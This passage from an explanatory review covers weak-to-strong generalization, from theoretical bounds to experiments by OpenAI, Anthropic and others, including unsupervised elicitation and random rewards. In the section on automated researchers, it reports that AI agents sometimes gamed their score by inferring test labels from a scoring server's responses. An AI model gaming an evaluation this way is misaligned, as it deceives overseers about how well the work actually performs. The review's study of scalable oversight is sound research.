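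The theorem requires a property called expansion. Roughly, if a large group of inputs contains a fraction p of the correctly labelled ones, its neighbours must include more than a fraction cp of the wrongly labelled ones. Let α be the share of a class that the teacher mislabels, which must be below one half. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and doesn't disagree with too many labels, the bound is

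student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2).

If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, c is 0.8 and the student disagrees with 10% of the labels, the student is wrong at most 8% of the time. Without expansion, the guaranteed limit would be 20%, since the student might disagree only with labels the teacher got right. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that, on most inputs, give the same answer as on most neighbouring inputs.

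The extra accuracy comes from the student's ability to recognize which inputs are alike. A student that only counts words lacks this ability. It can fit the labels perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", and it then repeats all the rule's mistakes. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences.

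On reviews that contained the key words, the student outperformed the rule for the negative class but not for the positive one. Among negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%, in the worst of five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the theory correctly predicted which class would improve. On reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, the student was wrong on 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, much better than guessing.

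Lang and colleagues criticize an earlier theory of such rules for applying the independence premise to the input, by assuming that the true label and the input are independent given the rule's label. If that were so, reading the review would add no information about the true label beyond the rule's label, and training a classifier would be pointless.

Expansion fails when a mistake covers a whole neighbourhood. If raters misjudge every summary that reports a relative risk, they will also misjudge paraphrases of those summaries, because the paraphrases report the same relative risk. The student's training data then contains no correct labels nearby. Developers can't rule this out from the labels alone, since measuring expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong.

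### Correcting an overconfident teacher

In the earlier example of a rater with noisy scores, moving each score halfway to the average reduced the error from 1 to 0.5. A student can make the same correction if its teacher reports the raw scores. But if the teacher has already made this correction, a student that moves the scores halfway to the average again raises the error from 0.5 to 0.625.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar result for ridge regression, which fits a linear function and penalizes large coefficients. The best penalty for the teacher is the variance of the noise in its training labels times the number of features per training example. If the teacher's penalty is at least that large, a student trained by the same method never does better. If the teacher's penalty is smaller, the teacher fits some of the noise,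 and a student with more examples than features can always do better with a small penalty. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

The student needs no knowledge of the target to outperform the teacher, because the gain comes from undoing the teacher's overfitting. The method can't correct a teacher that was regularized too strongly.

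Pretraining can give the student a further advantage. Moniri and Hassani let the student penalize coefficients less along a direction it learned in pretraining. The student's error then falls by an additional amount proportional to the square of the correlation between that direction and the target, so the student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty. But the teacher's errors along that direction also pass to the student with little reduction.

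### Learning a hard feature from easy cases

A teacher may also supply one skill while the student already has another. Moniri and Hassani give the example of conversing in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and grammar as well as logical reasoning. In their model, the teacher learns only the easy, language-specific part. The student learned the hard part in pretraining, and one training step on the teacher's labels adds the easy part without erasing the hard one. The theorem shows that the student's weights reflect both skills, but it doesn't give the student's accuracy. Moniri and Hassani also warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard skill.

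*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that a student can learn a feature during training that its teacher can't use, even when the student starts from random weights. In the paper's example, a dog in a picture can be recognized by an easy feature, its face, or a hard one, its tail. The teacher is a linear model that can use only the easy feature. When a picture shows both, the teacher labels it correctly because of the face. The student, a small nonlinear network, can learn from the same picture what a tail looks like. It can then recognize dogs in pictures that show only a tail, where the teacher guesses at random. The extra accuracy comes from the pictures and from the student's ability to use the hard feature.

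In a simulation, 40% of the examples had only easy features, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The teacher was right 85.1% of the time, about what a model would score by guessing on the examples with only hard features. A student trained on 75 examples labelled by the teacher memorized them and did no better than the teacher. With 2,000, it also fitted every label but clearly surpassed the teacher on new examples. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse.

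Oh and colleagues prove that in the last case there is a stopping time at which the student predicts the true label for every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled. They offer an explanation for the later decline but don't prove that it occurs. Once the student fits the correct labels, those labels have little further influence, and the remaining updates come mostly from the wrong ones. On altered images of handwritten digits, the largest average gain in accuracy was from 85.9% to 88.3%, with 1,000 training images. With 500 images, the student was less accurate than its teacher on average, but the gap was much smaller than the variation in the student's accuracy across the five runs.

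It matters that the teacher guesses at random when it sees only a tail. Suppose 30% of pictures show a face and a tail and another 30% show only a tail. If the teacher guesses, a tail comes with the right label in 45% of all pictures and the wrong one in 15%. If the teacher instead mislabeled every picture with only a tail, both figures would be 30%, and the labels would no longer show on balance which animal the tail belongs to.

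### A student with no advantage

In most of these accounts, the student has something the teacher lacks, such as better features or a better penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) removes every such advantage. Both models fit a linear function of p features without a penalty. When several functions fit equally well, both choose the one with the smallest coefficients. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs.

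If m is at least p, the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, the teacher's predictions don't determine all the coefficients, and the student keeps only the part of the teacher's coefficient vector that lies in the space spanned by the m inputs. The part it drops contains both signal and noise, so whether the student outperforms the teacher depends on which there is more of in that part.

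Suppose first that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Averaged over the choice of inputs, the student's error is then

(m/p) × teacher's error + (1 − m/p) × error from always predicting zero.

Zeinalpour and Najafi say that the student cannot gain in this case, which is right unless its teacher is worse than a model that always predicts zero.

Real data usually vary more in some directions than in others. A random sample of inputs mostly covers the directions with large variance, and the teacher's noise can be concentrated in the others, so the student may lose more noise than signal. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse the case in which the variance in the i-th direction is i^(−a). In the limit of many features, if a is between 1 and 2 and the teacher's labels were noisy, the student does better than the teacher when m is any fixed fraction of p below 1. If a is between 2 and about 2.4,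 m must exceed a critical fraction of p for the student to do better. With very few inputs, the student can do worse than the teacher because it loses too much signal.

This doesn't violate the data processing inequality. The new inputs are independent of the target, so the target, the teacher and the student form a Markov chain, and the student has no more information about the target than the teacher has. In Blackwell's terms, the student is a garbling of the teacher. But the inequality only limits information, and the teacher used its information badly by fitting the noise in its labels. Anyone who had the teacher could draw m inputs, drop the same part of its coefficients and get the same improvement.

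So no such student can beat a teacher that makes the best possible predictions from its data. This also explains the 0.25 threshold in Moniri and Hassani's example. In their model, ridge regression with that penalty computes the average of the target's possible values given the teacher's data, and no other estimate has a lower expected squared error.

Limited data filters out noise that lies mainly in directions with little variance, but not a consistent bias in a direction with large variance. For example, if the people who labelled the teacher's data preferred long summaries, and summaries vary greatly in length, the student will keep most of that preference.

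### How far a student can pull ahead

A student can't greatly outperform a teacher with which it almost always agrees. If they disagree on 3% of yes/no questions, the student's accuracy can be at most 3 percentage points higher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version for models that output probabilities. They measure both error and disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If D is the disagreement between teacher and student, then

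teacher's error − student's error ≤ C√D,

where C is a constant. Training on the teacher's labels reduces D, so it also reduces the largest possible gain. The same quantity limits how much worse the student can be, which means that the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar limit for calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A student that copies its teacher closely will be about as badly calibrated as the teacher. They also trained larger models for longer on a small model's judgments of which of two replies was harmless. Accuracy fell as the students agreed more with the teacher, and GPT-2-XL ended up below its teacher's 90.95%. This limit applies to students that imitate their teacher, so it doesn't show that human feedback lacks the information a better student would need.

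In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculate how large the gain can be in two-layer networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer. In this model, a wider network is stronger. For one simple class of targets, and under an assumption about the statistics of the random features, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's about a hundredfold. This matches a lower limit that other researchers proved in 2025. With more complicated targets or other stopping times, the gain can be smaller or disappear.

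### Choosing teachers by what the student inherits

A student drops some of its teacher's errors and keeps others, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. Li and Cai worked this out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026) for students that learn by a fixed linear method. For a projection like the one in the plane, the student's error is the error it would have with perfect labels plus the part of the labels' error that it can represent.

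The student confined to the horizontal axis shows how much this can matter. The true scores are again (0, 0).

| Labels the student learns from | Error of the labels | Student's scores | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher at (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Teacher at (2, 0) | 4 | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Average of teachers at (1, 2) and (1, −2) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Average of teachers at (1, 2) and (−1, 2) | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

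The last two rows matter when combining several raters. Averaging the first pair makes the labels much more accurate but doesn't help the student, because it removes only an error the student would have dropped anyway. Averaging the second pair removes the error the student would have kept. Li and Cai prove that weights chosen to make the combined labels as accurate as possible can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weights, relative to its error with perfect labels.

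Even unlimited unlabelled data can't determine which teachers to use. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs and the same predictions from two teachers, but different targets, so no method that uses only the inputs and predictions can distinguish them. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and reduces it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. The best weights for the two teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other.

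Correct labels can, and the number needed depends on the number of teachers, not the size of the student. With k teachers and n correct labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (k − 1)/n. Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data. It doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes the student's features, and it assumes that someone can provide correct labels.

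## Experiments in which weak models train stronger ones

Most of these theorems concern linear models or students with fixed features, but developers usually fine-tune the whole network. The evidence for large language models is experimental. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the OpenAI experiments with GPT-4.

For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers to make the teacher, then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels for new examples. To estimate the best the large model could do, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

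PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

The models were all from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of yes/no language questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the size of the gain varied greatly.

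| Task | PGR from ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Training partly on the student's own answers: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when the models were close in size | A chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next |
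| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the replies: a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

On the language questions, the improvement came from a confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own answers even where the teacher disagrees. For the largest students, it made up as much as three-quarters of the objective. The researchers also assumed in training that half the answers in each batch were yes, which was roughly true because they had balanced the datasets. This gave the student information about the true answers, but it made a significant difference in only a few settings.

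Students did learn some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 0.15, but identifying that point requires correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though larger networks can represent more of them, so students probably didn't drop mistakes just because they couldn't represent them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited data.

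The poor result on reward modelling matters because this task is the closest to RLHF. But the "correct answers" in that task were human raters' choices, so a strong model that rightly disagreed with a mistaken rater would be scored as wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well a weak model can teach a strong one to predict raters' choices, and can't show whether the strong model would correct their mistakes.

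### What the teacher knows and the student doesn't

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked why students gain more on some tasks than on others. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Two models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are independent. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

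similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also takes into account the probability each model gives to each answer.

The researchers paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks. The more similar the teacher was to the untrained student, the less the student improved (r = −0.85). Part of this correlation probably arises because a student that starts out near chance both disagrees with a trained teacher and has more room to improve. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation fell to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They acknowledge that they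 have not established causation.

Burns and colleagues had attributed the gains to eliciting what the students already knew. Goel and colleagues add a second explanation, "complementary knowledge" that the teacher has and the student lacks. To separate the two, they sorted test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model answered them correctly. Where only the ceiling model was right, students were right 71.9% of the time, so they had not simply copied the teacher. Where only the teacher was right, students were right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute entirely to knowledge transferred from the teacher. That claim is too strong, because on yes/no questions a student that departed at random from the ceiling model's wrong answers would also get some of these right.

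On average, the students were right 75.1% of the time before training and 82.5% after. The teachers were right 79.2% of the time and the ceiling models 86.3%, so these averages give a PGR of 0.46. Goel and colleagues argue that the real ceiling is 89.2%, the share of questions that either the teacher or the ceiling model answers correctly. Reaching it would require knowing which model to believe whenever they disagree. By the same calculation, two models that guess independently on yes/no questions would have a ceiling of 75%.

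In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer was correct. They trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it to select the labels it rated most likely to be correct on five other benchmarks. Of the eight students tested, one did significantly better when trained on the selected labels than on correct answers, two did significantly worse, and five showed no statistically significant difference.

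Like the log of skimmed summaries, the network helps the learner judge which labels to trust. The additional information came from true answers to related questions, and it was less useful when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

These experiments also show that PGR can credit training with accuracy the student already had. With a teacher that was right 43.1% of the time, OLMo2-7B reached 73.7% when trained on the selected labels and 73.8% when trained on correct answers, a PGR of almost 1. But it scored 65.1% before this training, which would already count as a PGR of 0.72. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring gains from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's.

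### Automated researchers

In another study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents designed the training methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The models judged which of two chat replies was better and whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct.

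The researchers tested each method on data like the training data and then on different data. For chat, they trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and used RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 for the second test. For mathematics, the second test used problems from AIME, a competition for school students. For code, it used harder problems from the same collection as the training problems.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data and achieved a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then achieved 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and achieved a little under three times the researchers' PGR. The agents sometimes gamed the score, for instance by working out test labels from the scoring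 server's responses, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the other tasks. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human-tuned baseline. The second achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. They explain that this method relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker on code.

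Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93 on chat, resembles the example of two groups and a hundred poor labels. It first searches the student's internal representations, without using labels, for a direction that reverses when the two replies swap places. Such a direction may separate better replies from worse ones, but it doesn't show which end means "better". The majority of the teacher's labels decides that, which supplies one bit of information. The method also uses the teacher's labels to choose training examples, so it takes more than one bit from them.

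### Combining the teacher's labels with the student's opinion

One method, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, combines a learned model of the teacher's errors with the student's prior. It works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. The strength of its preference gives a prior probability that each reply is better.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of comparison. The estimate depends on the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree.
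3. Use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the teacher's label.
4. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, use its new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeat once.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. The result depends on how reliable the teacher is on such comparisons.

| How often the teacher is right | Probability that A is better |
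| --- | --- |
| 90% | 21% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 90% |

A reliable teacher overrules the student, and a teacher that guesses has no effect. If the teacher is usually wrong on a certain kind of comparison, its choice of B is evidence for A. A learner could therefore benefit from raters who always misjudge summaries that report a relative risk.

The method estimates the teacher's error rates without access to correct answers. When teacher and student disagree, the labels alone can't show whether the teacher is unreliable or the student is overconfident, so the estimate relies on the student's prior being roughly right. If both models make the same mistake, the method will tend to keep that mistake.

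Wen and colleagues also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of chat preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The technical account identifies the method as the one with a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective" method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. The result therefore doesn't show that the method with a PGR of 0.97 would fail on a larger model.

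According to Wen and colleagues, the base model's preferences on these comparisons were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-letter answer and suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge. The later automated research in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did carry over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but it used benchmark scores instead of a weak teacher's labels.

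### What beating the labels shows

The students in these experiments often became more accurate than the labels they learned from. This refutes the claim that a model can't be more accurate than its feedback, but it doesn't contradict the bound that includes prior knowledge. Higher accuracy alone also doesn't prove that a student has more information than the labels contain, because a student can also improve by averaging out noise. The language tasks in Burns and colleagues' study provide better evidence that prior knowledge mattered, because larger pretrained students usually recovered more of the gap when they learned from the same teacher's labels.

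The experiments also used correct answers in several ways. Burns and colleagues trained the teachers on them. They also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks. In Anthropic's study, the agents could submit predictions to be scored against correct answers as often as they liked.

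Each score is a second source of feedback about the target. On a test of 1,000 yes/no questions, the number of right answers can take 1,001 values, so one score carries at most about 10 bits. A few hundred well-chosen submissions could reveal every answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The results on mathematics and code are stronger evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had developed those methods on chat data, although the researchers still allowed some tuning of the settings for the new tasks.

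Researchers can calculate a PGR only when they know the correct answers. When the agents' second method made the student worse on code, the researchers could tell only because they had those answers. Developers who used the method on a task that humans can't judge might not notice a similar decline.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

In its summary, Anthropic says the weak model "stands in for humans". Burns and colleagues had already given two reasons this substitution could make the results too optimistic.

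One limitation of these experiments is that pretraining text contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, so those answers may be unusually easy to elicit. A skill that no person has would not appear in the text in the same way. To test whether this matters, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to train student models that had been pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the images correctly and the best student 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same student trained on correct labels. So prior knowledge can help even when pretraining included no examples of the task, at least in image classification.

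The other reason is that pretraining text contains a lot about what people think and the mistakes they make, but much less about the mistakes of small language models. A capable student may therefore find human errors much easier to copy.

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error in the labels matters. In one experiment on science questions, the teachers used only some of the features available to the students, so the students could represent every mistake and hardly improved on their teachers. When the researchers replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the students became much more accurate than their labels. When the researchers added random errors to a teacher's labels, the students recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy, correcting the random errors but not the teacher's own mistakes.

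In the most extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's label to each prompt as a stated opinion, so the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

Human raters' errors are neither completely random nor printed in the prompt. Some resemble language models' errors. Goel and colleagues note that models acting as judges favour longer texts and options in certain positions, and that human annotators sometimes do too. But the teacher models in these experiments err largely because they are small. A person may understand the question and still misjudge the answer because they skimmed it or found it flattering, and a student model trained on a lot of text about people may be able to predict when this will happen.

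A student that can predict raters' errors could correct them, as a learner with a list of wrong labels can, but ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing those errors. High PGRs with small models as teachers therefore can't establish that the same methods would work with human raters. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this more directly by having third-grade children supervise a strong model and seeing whether the results are similar.

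## Experiments with no labels or uninformative ones

Even the weak teachers in the previous section gave labels that carried some information about the answers. Other researchers removed that information, either by giving the model no labels or by assigning rewards at random. If the feedback is independent of both the target and the learner's prior knowledge, I(Y*;S|W) is zero and the corrected bound becomes

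I(Y*;Θ) ≤ I(Y*;W).

According to the original argument, training with no labels or uninformative ones should be useless. If accuracy rises anyway, the improvement must come from computation or from what the model already had, including the unlabelled questions.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method by which a pretrained language model labels its own training examples. Each example is a claim to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "reply A is more helpful than reply B". The method looks for a set of labels with a high score:

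score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

To calculate mutual predictability, the method hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. People supply the rules for contradictions, such as that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. Without these rules, the method could score well by giving every example the same label. The constant α, usually 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

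Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. There are 16 ways to label the four claims, and the rule that opposite claims need opposite labels leaves four. If the model has learned to associate honesty with correct code, that association favors two of these, and the model's learned meaning of "harmless" determines which of the two is chosen. People therefore supply two of the four bits through the rule, and the pretrained model supplies the other two.

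Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, favouring those that a consistency rule connects to examples with labels. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
3. Choose the label that the model finds most likely after seeing the other labelled examples.
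4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and later in the search.

Researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples. The results with Llama 3.1 models were close to those with correct labels.

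| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

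In the Alpaca experiment, a model without labels predicted the majority view of four people better than a model trained on human labels that each came from one person. The test treated that majority view as the right answer, so the result doesn't show that the model understood helpfulness better than people do.

The blog posts are a better test of whether a model can exceed its potential supervisors. Five people judged 100 pairs and were right 60% of the time, while the model was right about 80% of the time. Their labels on 48 training pairs were right 53.8% of the time, and using them as examples gave worse results than ICM.

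Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. They used a faster version of ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, then trained the assistant on these labels with the usual RLHF procedure. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained the same way on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly measure human preferences.

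In a direct test of the two reward models, each trained on 5,000 pairs, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult sets of questions, it was right 66% of the time, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. The human labels contained information that the search did not find in the pretrained model.

### How much the search contributed

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods work nearly as well on these tasks. Showing models a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model what the task is and what form an answer should take. Feeding the model's predictions back as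 examples, after removing contradictions, recovered 83–100%.

These successes depended on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels improved by about 10 more percentage points. The methods without labels improved less, and in most cases they didn't improve at all or fell to near chance. The researchers think the larger set of correct labels taught the models something new, which a method can't do if it only elicits what they already know.

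They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment relied on labels, because its consistency rule used the correct answers to decide which claims must have the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. The dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers, and the rule required the same label for all four. A model that can identify only London as wrong can then reject the other three. This works like the earlier example of two groups, except that here the rule used the correct answers to sort the claims.

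On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues found that with their own prompts the model was right about 75% of the time before seeing any examples, compared with about 65% in the original study. ICM's improvement may therefore be smaller than first reported, although the model still did better than the five people. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original program on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, even though Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same.

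### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method, ICM, had to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They asked ICM only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

The model could identify which poems mentioned the sun. But nothing in its pretraining or in the poems indicated that this person cared whether they did, so under the bound it could learn nothing about the preference. A few reliable answers to well-chosen comparisons could have pointed the model to it.

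A search without labels can therefore replace feedback only when the pretrained model already connects the task description with the intended answer. "Correct" has a fairly settled meaning for a mathematics solution, but "better" can mean many things for a poem, and the model will use whichever meaning its pretraining favors.

### Where the supervision comes from

In their theory of self-improvement, Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to all of them together:

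χ = Σ log₂ p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Each answer's probability depends on the answers before it. The negative of coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the answers under the model's probabilities, so the most coherent set of answers has the shortest description. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

Their example concerns what sauce a person puts on burgers and on fries. The model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, which pair mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer and has the best chance of being right for both foods. But mustard is likelier for burgers alone and ketchup for fries alone (0.35 each), so choosing them would give more right answers on average, 0.7 instead of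 0.6. Greater coherence therefore doesn't always mean greater expected accuracy.

For a learner that balances coherence against its fit to some correct labels, the main theorem says that the lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the distribution that generates the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. The theorem requires three conditions:

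- The labelled questions are a random sample of the questions the learner has to answer.
- The order of the questions doesn't affect the joint probability of the answers, which is only approximately true of language models.
- The guarantee fails with probability δ, where δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers.

The last condition makes the theorem weak when labels are scarce. The bound subtracts about √(2 log₂(1/δ)/N) from the accuracy, where N is the number of correct labels. If the answers take 10 bits to describe and log₂(1/δ) is 100, the learner needs about 200 correct labels before the theorem guarantees anything. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method with the best lower bound may not be the most accurate in practice.

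ICM used no correct labels for training, so this theorem doesn't cover it. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining has already served as the labelled data, so that looking for coherence alone is equivalent to balancing coherence against the examples seen in pretraining. This would hold only if the number of unlabelled questions were roughly comparable to the number of relevant examples in pretraining. The conjecture fits the failure on the poems, since pretraining included no examples of that person's taste.

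In one of their experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. When GPT-5 was told to write convincing but wrong solutions, the small model assigned them higher probabilities than honest ones if it saw each solution alone. It could separate the two kinds better by measuring how much solutions to related problems helped predict one another. Qiu and colleagues conclude that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. This conclusion is too strong, because a widely shared misconception can also produce answers that predict one another.

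### Features that stand out more than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset contains another pattern that a model picks up more readily than truth. Because ICM takes a lot of compute, they instead tested a method that needs less and repeatedly reuses the model's own predictions as examples. They also tested several methods that look for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true from false claims.

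In one test, each prompt contained two solutions to a mathematics problem and said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. It changed by less than 5 points for most methods when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 points when one solution was in a different tense. The researchers think the character's opinion had a larger effect because it was more salient to the model.

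Another test used political statements, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, the predictions of nearly all the methods still matched political leaning better than correctness. This is the problem of pointing to the wrong concept, but raters didn't cause it here. The model's prior made political leaning the easiest way to divide the statements.

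Most earlier tests had also used roughly equal numbers of true and false claims. Canavan and colleagues trained methods on sets of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, then measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would score 50%. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that relied on them exceeded 75%. A method trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems, however, some methods worked as well after seeing only wrong solutions as after seeing a balanced set, though they did much worse after seeing only correct ones.

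The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. The methods were roughly equally confident in both, even when they judged the mathematics well.

Some of these datasets are artificial, and Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model. But people would most want a method without labels for questions they can't answer themselves, and such failures would be hard to notice on those questions.

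### Rewards assigned at random

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward normally depends on whether an answer is correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced it with a random reward. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

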